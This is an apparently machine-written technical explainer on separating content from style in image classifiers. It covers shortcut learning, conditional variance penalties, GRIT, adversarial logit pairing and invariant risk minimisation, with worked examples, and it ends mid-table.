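# Separating content from style in image representations for robustness

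## What content and style features are, and why image classifiers confuse them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. The pixels of a photograph depend on the object in it, but also on the light, the camera and the file format. Researchers try to separate content from style so that the classifier's decision depends only on the object and the classifier still works when these other factors change.

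Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, trained a network to tell whether the person in a photograph wears glasses, using celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. They compressed the training photographs with glasses more heavily as JPEG files, which lowered their quality in a way the human eye barely notices. The network did well on new photographs with the same pattern. When the researchers instead degraded the photographs without glasses, it got most of the test set wrong, because it had learned to rely largely on image quality.

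The researchers planted that pattern, but such patterns also arise by accident. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images. Its real photographs are JPEG files, while its generated images are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. When the team compressed the generated images, detectors began to classify them as real. That could be because compression destroys the faint traces that a generator leaves, so the team repeated the test on real photographs in PNG format, which have no such traces. One detector recognised 80.45% of them as real before compression, 94.84% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. The problem persists in one collection that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) analyses, where all real images share one JPEG compression table and all generated images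 share another, so a program could separate the two classes from the file header alone.

### Definitions

Content features are the factors behind an image that are relevant to its label and should stay the same when conditions change. Style features are the factors that can change without changing the label, such as brightness, colour, pose or image quality. Some papers call content features "core", "stable" or "invariant", and many call a style feature that a classifier exploits a "shortcut". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut.

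A spurious correlation is a link between style and label that holds in the training data but may not hold in later data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can learn to classify the landscape and ignore the animal, and then mislabel a cow on a beach. Other spurious correlations come from objects that tend to appear together, including many of the 124 that *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects for testing large vision-language models. For example, a model may mistake a person walking with ski poles for someone skiing.

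Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In the kind that matters most here, the style associated with each label changes but the content stays the same.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the fault, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, so both contain the same spurious correlation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new drawings with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position. At least three rules fit the training drawings: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were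 smaller. Nothing in the drawings favors shape, the rule a person would pick, over the other two.

### Why ordinary training rewards style

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's prediction and $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The sum has no term for where a feature comes from, so using any feature that helps predict the label on these $n$ images lowers the sum.

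Style sometimes adds information that the content lacks, and even a perfect learner will then use it. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ produces a consequence $X_2$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear least-squares prediction of $Y$ gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$. But the prediction's error has no upper limit if something later sets $X_2$ to an arbitrary value.

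The eyeglasses case is more puzzling because the glasses alone determine the label, so image quality adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified version in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example had one stable feature equal to the label, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and had values ten times larger, and 298 dimensions of noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with the usual classification loss. It classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

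Puli and colleagues' explanation depends on which of the many perfect solutions training reaches. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient training moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side. Because the shortcut's values are large, even a small weight on it has a large effect on the output. The shortcut disagrees with the label on a tenth of the examples, and the classifier fits those by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with noise requires smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the stable feature, provided that the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are rare enough and there are enough noise dimensions. The proof covers linear models, though they saw the same behaviour in neural networks.

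Theoretical work also examines how easily a network learns each feature. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear model relies on style over content when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the style and content features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which style agrees with the label. The paper checks this condition on synthetic data. If style agrees with the label 90% of the time, it needs to be only slightly more than 1.25 times as strong as content. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network on a task where content is harder to compute than style. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can capture, but it also correlates with a linear shortcut. The shortcut competes with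 the true signal and eventually suppresses it.

Careful tuning on held-out data from the same distribution does not fix this, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance on style by replacing an example's content with unrelated content and checking whether the prediction still follows the old label. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty on the size of the weights, the expected reliance is zero. But a moderate penalty usually improves accuracy on new data of the same kind, and at the penalty that improves it most, reliance on style is positive and increases with the penalty.

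The loss function explains why that result has a zero when the linear classifier failed at almost the same task. Squared error pulls every prediction towards its exact target, whereas the usual classification loss only pushes predictions further to the correct side, so the classifier can still rely on the large, easy-to-use shortcut. Similarly, Puli and colleagues prove that when examples outnumber dimensions, a linear classifier that keeps every example equally far from the boundary uses only the stable feature.

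### The causal picture

A causal model describes which factors produce which others. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use one in which the label $Y$ and the identity of the object, $ID$, produce the content $C$; the label, the identity, chance and outside conditions produce the style $S$; and content and style together produce the image $X$:

$$C = k_c(Y, ID), \qquad S = k_s(Y, ID, \varepsilon) + \Delta, \qquad X = k_x(C, S)$$

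The functions $k$ can take almost any smooth form, $\varepsilon$ represents chance, and $\Delta$ is a style intervention, which changes the style but not the content. In the eyeglasses example, $Y$ is whether there are glasses, $ID$ is the person, and $S$ includes the JPEG quality. The spurious correlation arises because $S$ depends on $Y$. A new $\Delta$ can break this correlation at any time without changing the content for a given label and person.

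In this model, the label comes before the image. That fits a person who goes out to photograph a cow better than it fits an annotator who labels an existing picture.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, leave out the label and let the content influence the style directly, but never the reverse. This has an awkward consequence. If content shapes style, then anyone who knows the content can partly guess the style, so no method can keep all of the content and shed every trace of style.

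Whether a feature is content or style depends on the task. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether the colour grey is an integral part of "elephant", or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Treating grey as content may be safe for a conservationist's camera, but not for a program that sorts children's drawings. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiments, glasses are content when the network detects glasses, but style when the same architecture tells men from women. No algorithm can work out this division from the pixels alone, because it depends on what people decide the label means.

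### What a trainer may know

Since images and labels leave the division open, every remedy needs some further knowledge, and the remedies differ mainly in what that knowledge is.

A trainer may know that several images share a label and show the same object, such as photographs of one person wearing glasses. These images form a group, and whatever varies within it counts as style, even if nobody can name it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use this by penalizing variation in the model's predictions within each group. Only a small fraction of the images needs to be marked with the identity of the object or person shown.

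An image and its altered copy also form a group. The trainer brightens the image, crops it or saves it at lower quality, and only the chosen property changes. The drawback is that the trainer has to choose the property beforehand. von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this choice is arguably weak supervision, because people pick the alterations with an idea of what should stay the same.

An environment is a set of images gathered under one condition, such as one hospital or one camera. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the association between cows and grass varies across environments, while the shape of a cow does not. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping only the associations that stay the same across environments. They note that common practice discards the record of which environment each image came from. The makers of the MNIST digit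 collection, for example, mixed the handwriting of different writers across the training and test sets. In medicine, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. But a hospital label does not identify which scans show the same patient, and it helps little if the spurious correlation is equally strong in every environment.

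Separating style from content is hardest when the class label is the only information available. Pictures of two different men differ in both content and style, so requiring constant predictions across the whole class does not isolate style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried this and saw no improvement on shifted data. Anyone training a classifier with only class labels has to define style some other way, usually with one of the tools below.

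### Encoders, generators and adversarial training

An encoder is a network $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers, $z = g(x)$, called the image's latent representation or embedding. If content $c$ and style $s$ occupy separate parts of $z$, so that $z = (c, s)$, researchers call the representation disentangled, and a classifier that uses only $c$ is unaffected by changes in $s$.

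Widely used encoders do not separate content from style so cleanly. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them. For some encoders trained to match pictures with text, a linear classifier could use the embeddings alone to identify which of six JPEG settings an image had, with over 80% accuracy. Such traces also affected predictions about objects. The researchers photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each picture to search for the other photograph of the same scene. Some encoders that found it almost every time dropped below 85% when the competing pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. Encoders trained on heavily altered copies of images were affected least, which suggests that the alterations help, although Ramos and colleagues could not establish the cause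 for models whose training data are private.

A variational autoencoder pairs an encoder with a second network, the decoder. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the image's code. The model then samples a code from the distribution these define, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. This objective does not by itself separate content from style, but variants for grouped images separate them by forcing part of the code to be the same across the group.

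Image generators turn a latent code, often random numbers, into a picture, but they don't turn pictures back into codes. In some generators the code enters at several layers. Early layers mostly control pose and overall shape, while late layers control colour and fine texture. Changing only the code that enters the late layers is a practical but approximate way to intervene on style.

Style transfer can also work inside a network. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that shows where some pattern occurs. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, its feature statistics, carry much of the visual style, while the arrangement of values over the grid carries more of the content. To give image $a$ the style of image $b$, one replaces each channel $h_a$ with

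$$\sigma_b \, \frac{h_a - \mu_a}{\sigma_a} + \mu_b$$

Adversarial training changes the training problem itself, from an average into a contest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in B} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

For each image, an inner search looks for the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $B$, that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient uphill for a few steps. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. In the classic version, $\delta$ is a tiny change to the pixels. If $\delta$ instead changes a generator's code or feature statistics, the search returns a worst-case style, whereas plain augmentation picks a style at random. $B$ must be wide enough to give useful protection, but if it is too wide, the search may alter the content so that the label no longer fits.

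### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can prove that a method must find the content, or withstand a shift, under certain assumptions, but they don't establish whether photographs satisfy those assumptions. In experiments with a planted style shift, researchers know which feature is spurious and can check whether the classifier still uses it, so their conclusions are narrower but more certain. Researchers can also train a second model to predict content or style from a representation, which shows what information is present but not whether the classifier uses it. Adversarial training studies test whether training on worst-case styles also improves robustness to shifts that the search for those styles never produced. Benchmark comparisons test whether any of these methods still improve on carefully tuned ordinary training and large pretrained models when the data contain unplanned shifts.

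## What theory proves about grouping pictures of the same object

If two photographs show the same person wearing glasses, a glasses detector should give both the same score. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen add this requirement to the training loss as a conditional variance penalty. They prove, under fairly strict assumptions, that a classifier trained with this penalty is robust to changes in style.

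### The penalty

The trainer has $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and, for some of them, an identifier such as the person's name. Images with the same label and the same identifier form a group, and an image without an identifier forms a group of its own. With $m$ groups in total, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen minimise

$$\hat L(\theta) + \lambda\, \hat C_\theta, \qquad \hat C_\theta = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_m}{m}$$

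$\hat L(\theta)$ is the average loss that ordinary training minimises, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $V_j$ is the variance of the predictions in group $j$, their average squared distance from their mean. In classification they apply the penalty to the logits, the raw scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

Pictures in the same group must have the same label and the same identifier. Photographs of one person with and without glasses belong to different groups, because the detector has to tell them apart.

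A group with a single image has no variance and adds nothing, so without any larger groups the method reduces to ordinary training. Single images still count in $m$, so with 100 pairs among 10,000 images, only about 1% of the groups contribute, and $\lambda$ has to be larger to have the same effect. Networks train on small batches, and the members of a group must be in the same batch. If few groups have more than one image, some batches contain none of them, which makes the optimisation harder.

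The penalty targets one part of the variance of the predictions. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\theta(X)\big) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_\theta(X) \mid Y, ID)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(X) \mid Y, ID]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

A glasses detector needs variance between groups, since people with glasses must get different scores from people without. The conditional variance penalty reduces only the variance within groups. Weight decay (also called a ridge penalty), the standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks predictions overall and so reduces both kinds of variance.

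### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes the score $a \times \text{content} + b \times \text{style}$ and predicts "glasses" when the score is positive. Two pictures of the same person wearing glasses both have content 1, but their styles are 2 and 0. With $a = b = 1$, the scores are 3 and 1. Each is 1 away from their average of 2, so the within-group variance is 1. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, both scores are 1 and the variance is 0.

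Ordinary training favors the classifier that uses style ($b = 1$) over the one that ignores it ($b = 0$). The logistic loss, which is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ for a picture with glasses, averages 0.18 on these two pictures when $b = 1$ and 0.31 when $b = 0$, because style moves one score further to the correct side. With the penalty added, the classifier that ignores style has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13.

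If the style changes to $-2$ while the content stays at 1, the classifier with $b = 1$ gives a score of $1 - 2 = -1$ and wrongly predicts no glasses. The classifier with $b = 0$ still gives 1.

Adding a second person, without glasses, shows why weight decay does not help. This person's two pictures have content $-1$ and styles 0 and $-2$.

| Weights | Scores with glasses | Scores without glasses | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Score with glasses after the shift |
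|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 1$ | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 1 | 4 | −1 (wrong) |
| $a = 0.5,\ b = 0.5$ | 1.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 (wrong) |
| $a = 1,\ b = 0$ | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (right) |

Halving both weights, as weight decay might, divides both variances by four, so their ratio stays at one quarter and the classifier makes the same mistake. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen measured this ratio in a trained network and found that their penalty lowered it but stronger weight decay did not.

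The penalty has four versions, because it can apply to the prediction or the loss and can use the variance or the standard deviation within each group. In the example with $a = b = 1$, the variance and standard deviation of the score are both 1. The two losses are 0.05 and 0.31, so the variance of the loss is about 0.018 and its standard deviation about 0.13. The versions based on the loss give less weight to differences between predictions that are already confident and correct. In a comparison on face photographs, the four versions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The choice of version matters more for the theory, because the theorem on small shifts holds for the standard deviation of the loss.

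### Theorem 1: unlimited style shifts

For both theorems, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define the worst-case loss $L_\xi(\theta)$ as the highest expected loss that any style shift of size up to $\xi$ can cause. Theorem 1 concerns $L_\infty$, the limit when shifts may be arbitrarily large. It covers logistic regression, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, $x^\top\theta$. The image has to follow the model

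$$X = k_x(C) + W S$$

in which $C$ is the content, $S$ is a list of $q$ style numbers and the matrix $W$ turns each style number into a fixed pattern of pixel changes. Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel fits this model. Rotation does not, because the pixels that change depend on the object. Nor does JPEG compression, so the theorem does not strictly cover the eyeglasses experiment.

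The theorem needs four further conditions:

- As in the causal model described earlier, the label and the identifier fix the content, so pictures in the same group differ only in style.
- Within every group, the style can take any value in some small region around zero. It therefore varies in all $q$ directions.
- The matrix $W$ has full rank, which means that no style number duplicates the effect of the others on the pixels.
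- As the dataset grows, the number of grouped examples $n - m$ reaches at least $q$ with near certainty. A pair counts as one grouped example and a group of three as two.

Under these conditions, ordinary training has infinite worst-case loss with probability 1. With $\lambda \to \infty$, the worst-case loss of the penalised classifier converges to the lowest value that any weights can achieve:

$$L_\infty(\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}}) = \infty, \qquad L_\infty(\hat\theta_{\text{penalised}}) \to \inf_\theta L_\infty(\theta)$$

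The proof for ordinary training has two steps. First, if a model puts any weight on style, however small, and style shifts have no limit, a large enough shift can move the score arbitrarily far to the wrong side. Second, ordinary training puts some weight on style with probability one. If it put none, the slope of the loss at its minimum would still have to be zero in every direction, including the style directions. But the slope in a style direction is then a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the random style values in the training images, and the probability that the sum exactly cancels the fixed number is zero.

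This argument works even without a spurious correlation, because chance fluctuations in a finite dataset are enough to produce a non-zero weight. The theorem does not give the size of that weight, so a model whose loss is infinite under infinite shifts may still perform well under any realistic change of brightness. The argument also assumes that the loss has a minimum. Without weight decay, the logistic loss has none when a straight boundary separates the training classes perfectly.

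The proof for the penalised classifier takes $\lambda$ to be infinite, which forces the scores within each group to be equal. Two pictures in a group have the same content, so they differ by $W(S_i - S_{i'})$, and equal scores mean that $\theta$ is perpendicular to this difference. If there are at least $q$ such differences, they span all the style directions, so a $\theta$ perpendicular to all of them ignores style. For a large dataset, minimising the training loss over the remaining choices of $\theta$ then gives the best classifier that ignores style.

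In the proof, a few identifiers can suffice because the same $W$ applies to every image, so the style directions found in a few grouped pictures are those of the whole dataset. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also simulate a case the theorem doesn't cover, in which a point's distance from the origin is content and its angle is style. With enough weight on the penalty, the network learned the correct circular boundary there too.

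### Theorem 2: small style shifts

An infinite penalty is rarely practical, since style may help as long as conditions stay the same. Theorem 2 links a finite $\lambda$ to the size of the shift that the trainer wants to withstand:

$$\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_F\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{F_0}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big] + \sqrt{\xi}\; C_\theta + O(\max\{\xi, \zeta\})$$

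The left side is the worst-case loss over the set $\mathcal{F}_\xi$ of style shifts of size up to $\xi$. On the right, $F_0$ is the training distribution, $C_\theta$ is the average standard deviation of the loss within groups, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on how much the style varies within any group. The last term is an error that shrinks with $\xi$ and $\zeta$. Training with $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$ minimises the worst-case loss up to this error.

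The size of a shift is measured relative to the variation within groups. For a single style number with within-group standard deviation $s$, a shift of $\delta$ has size $\xi = \delta^2/s^2$, so $\sqrt{\xi}$ and $\lambda$ are both in units of standard deviations. If photographs of the same person vary little in brightness, even a moderate change in lighting is a large shift.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen assume that the average loss changes smoothly with the style, with a bounded second derivative, so that a straight line approximates it well over short distances. They also assume the limit $\zeta$. A small shift in style then changes the loss by roughly the slope times the shift, and the worst shift of size $\xi$ changes it by $\sqrt{\xi}$ times the slope measured in within-group standard deviations. The loss also varies among the pictures of one group because their styles differ, and its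 standard deviation is approximately the same slope. The variation within groups therefore predicts how the loss will respond to a later shift.

The two pictures from the worked example show how this approximation worsens as the shift grows. If they are the whole population and $a = b = 1$, the average loss is 0.181, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.132 and the standard deviation of the style is 1. For a shift of 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of $0.181 + 0.1 \times 0.132 = 0.194$, close to the actual loss of 0.197 when both styles fall by 0.1. For a shift of 3, it predicts 0.58, but lowering both styles by 3 gives scores of 0 and $-2$ and a loss of 1.41. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen warn that higher-order terms can dominate under larger shifts.

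The theorem also defines $\xi$ by averaging the shift over all groups, but its formula is accurate to first order only if the limit applies to each group separately. Under the average limit, a shift concentrated on the groups whose loss is most sensitive to style can increase the loss more. The added term then involves the square root of the average variance, which is never smaller than the average standard deviation.

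The theorem also describes population quantities, which are averages over all possible images. A trainer has only estimates from a finite sample, and the result carries over only if these estimates are accurate for all candidate weights at once. Nobody knows $\xi$ in advance either. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest $\lambda$ that does not considerably raise the loss on held-out data. This rule sets how much accuracy to give up under unchanged conditions, but does not estimate how large a shift to expect.

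### Groups that vary too little or too much

The penalty has no effect on a style that stays the same within every group. If both pictures in the worked example had style 2, their scores would both be 3, and the within-group variance would be zero even though $b = 1$. This happens in practice if, for example, a hospital always scans a given patient on the same machine. Theorem 1 rules it out by assuming that style varies in every direction within a group.

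*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this assumption fails. They study linear classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained network, using pairs of images that should get the same prediction. They prove that if a method removes fewer directions than the style has, and the classifier relies on a remaining style direction, some later distribution makes the classifier's error rate approach 100% and its loss grow without limit.

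Their experiment on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car, shows a milder form of this failure. They trained a classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of each pair, which for pairs is the conditional variance penalty up to a constant factor. With 256 pairs that differed only in background, accuracy under a background shift rose from 45.4% to 85.7%, but accuracy under a shift of the second object fell from 76.0% to 65.1% because the classifier relied more on that object. For the worst combination of car, background and object, accuracy was 20.4% with ordinary training, 52.9% with background pairs, 42.6% with object pairs and 68.3% with an equal mix of the two. The three sets of pairs were the same size, so the mixed set did better because its pairs were more varied.

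The opposite problem arises when content varies within a group. For example, two X-rays of one patient with pneumonia may show different amounts of affected lung, so the penalty also discourages the classifier from using the disease itself. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model, content cannot vary within a group because the label and the identifier determine it.

Bai and colleagues calculate the cost for pairs whose differences contain random noise in every direction, including content directions. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, their upper bound on the loss after a shift includes the terms

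$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda \sigma^2}{2}\,\|w_c\|^2}_{\text{lost content}} + \underbrace{\frac{\rho^2}{8\lambda\,(g + \sigma^2)}}_{\text{remaining style}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $w_c$ are the weights of the best classifier that uses only content, $\rho$ is the size of the later shift, and $g$ is the amount by which the pairs vary in the style direction they cover least. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the reliance on style but suppresses more content. Without noise, the cost in content disappears and an infinite $\lambda$ removes the style term as well, in agreement with Theorem 1. With noise, the two terms together never fall below

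$$\frac{\rho\,\|w_c\|\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{g + \sigma^2}}$$

for any $\lambda$, and collecting more pairs does not lower this value. Since the bound is an upper limit, the actual loss may be smaller.

The bound also includes the loss of the best content-only classifier before the shift, and a term for chance variation in a finite set of pairs, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A final term reflects changes in the content itself, such as a new mix of frames and sunglasses. Even a classifier that ignores style completely can have a higher loss on the new mix, and using pairs does not prevent this.

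Bai and colleagues propose GRIT, which uses the same pairs differently. It computes the differences between the features of each pair, finds the $r$ directions in which these differences vary most, and removes those directions from the features before training the classifier. The penalty weakens every direction in proportion to its variation, noise included, whereas GRIT removes the chosen directions completely and leaves the others unchanged. If $r$ is at least the number of style directions, the error from estimating them shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. If $r$ is larger than necessary, GRIT may also remove content.

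In a test on handwritten digits with two colour cues and artificial noise in the pairs, the penalty was competitive with GRIT when there were few pairs. With 4,096 pairs, GRIT reached 80.0% accuracy after both cues reversed, compared with 71.4% for the penalty. Across eight training objectives on two other datasets, GRIT had the higher average in 15 of 16 comparisons. These results depend on choosing $r$ and the penalty's strength well. Bai and colleagues chose them using validation data that included style information or held-out conditions, which many people training models lack. Their theory also requires style to occupy straight directions in the feature space, much as Theorem 1 requires it in the pixels.

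*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022), later a chapter of the thesis *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023), compares two ways of using altered copies of an image in linear regression. One adds the copies to the training data, and the other also penalises differences between a copy and its original. The analysis shows that the penalty makes more efficient use of the data, because it directly enforces that the alteration is irrelevant, whereas a model trained without it must learn this from the labels. It also shows that if the alterations sometimes change the correct label, forcing exact agreement is a mistake, but a penalty of finite strength still has an advantage.

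*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a separate corrective update of the weights, which is stronger when the network's outputs for a pair differ. It also uses image-editing models to create pairs that are hard to photograph, such as portraits that differ only in the person's apparent gender. These pairs can fill gaps in the available groups, but someone first has to know which style is missing.

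### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial examples are images whose pixels have been changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier fail. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a defence that penalises the squared difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. The variance of two predictions $f$ and $f'$ is $(f - f')^2/4$, so this defence is the conditional variance penalty, up to a constant factor, with the original image as the identifier. Kannan and colleagues argued that adversarial training only teaches a network to give both images the same label, and doesn't teach it that the attacked copy is more similar to its original than to any other image of the class.

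They tested the defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker knows the network completely, may change each pixel value by up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, and tries to produce a particular wrong label. They reported 27.9% accuracy against this attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

Stronger attacks removed most of this advantage. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. They ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the intended wrong label for 98.6% of the images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

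Engstrom and colleagues also examined how the loss changes around an image. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier with logit pairing, so gradient-based attacks needed more steps, but they still succeeded. They note that adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, while the version of logit pairing they analysed minimises the loss on clean images and uses the attacked copies only in the penalty.

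In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on three smaller datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (both small photographs). They varied the size and number of the attack's steps and restarted it from many random points. The table gives percentage accuracy under their strongest attack.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
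|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Pairing random clean images | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean training images | 88.9 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training, half of the images attacked | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| The same with logit pairing | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| The same with logit pairing | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

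Logit pairing raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points when half of the training images were attacked, but made little difference or lowered accuracy when all of them were. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Mosbach and colleagues also could not tell whether the gains were real or appeared only because a distorted loss surface still hindered their attack.

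The method that pairs random clean images is a useful control because the two images usually belong to different classes, so making them agree does not separate content from style. It still reached 62.4% accuracy on MNIST under a standard attack, but only 4.1% under the strongest one. Kannan and colleagues suspected that this kind of pairing works by making the logits smaller. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) attributes part of the effect of adversarial logit pairing to the same cause. Shrinking all logits by a common factor lowers the penalty without changing any decision. The conditional variance penalty has the same weakness at finite $\lambda$. In the worked example, halving both weights reduced the within-group variance from 1 to 0.25 but left the classifier just as dependent on style.

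Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen left open whether their penalty can defend against adversarial examples, and their theorems give little reason to expect that it can. Theorem 1 requires the differences within groups to span every direction in which images may later change. Grouping an image with its attacked copy covers only the direction that the training attack found, and a later attacker can search for others.

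## What theory proves about grouping by environment

A trainer who knows only which environment each image came from has no groups and so cannot use the conditional variance penalty. The trainer can still check whether a feature predicts the label the same way in every environment.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In the three-variable example by Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Suppose the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Only the best prediction from the cause, $X_1$, stays the same, with a weight of 1 in both environments. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone has a weight of 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, and the best prediction from both variables also changes.

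Ordinary training pools the data and misses this. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments.

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the network into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

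$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires that retraining the classifier on any single environment $e$, with $\Phi$ fixed, would not lower $R^e$. A representation that includes the grass behind a cow violates the constraint if the best weight on grass differs between countries.

Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

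$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if neither more nor less confident predictions would lower the loss in that environment.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

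A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments, so ordinary training favors it. But the best score for colour is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in one environment and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the other. A colour rule fitted to the pooled data uses 1.73, which is too high for the first and too low for the second, and its penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives, is 0.015. For shape, the best score is $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The shape rule's loss, summed over both environments, is 0.28 higher than the colour rule's, so its total loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

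| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
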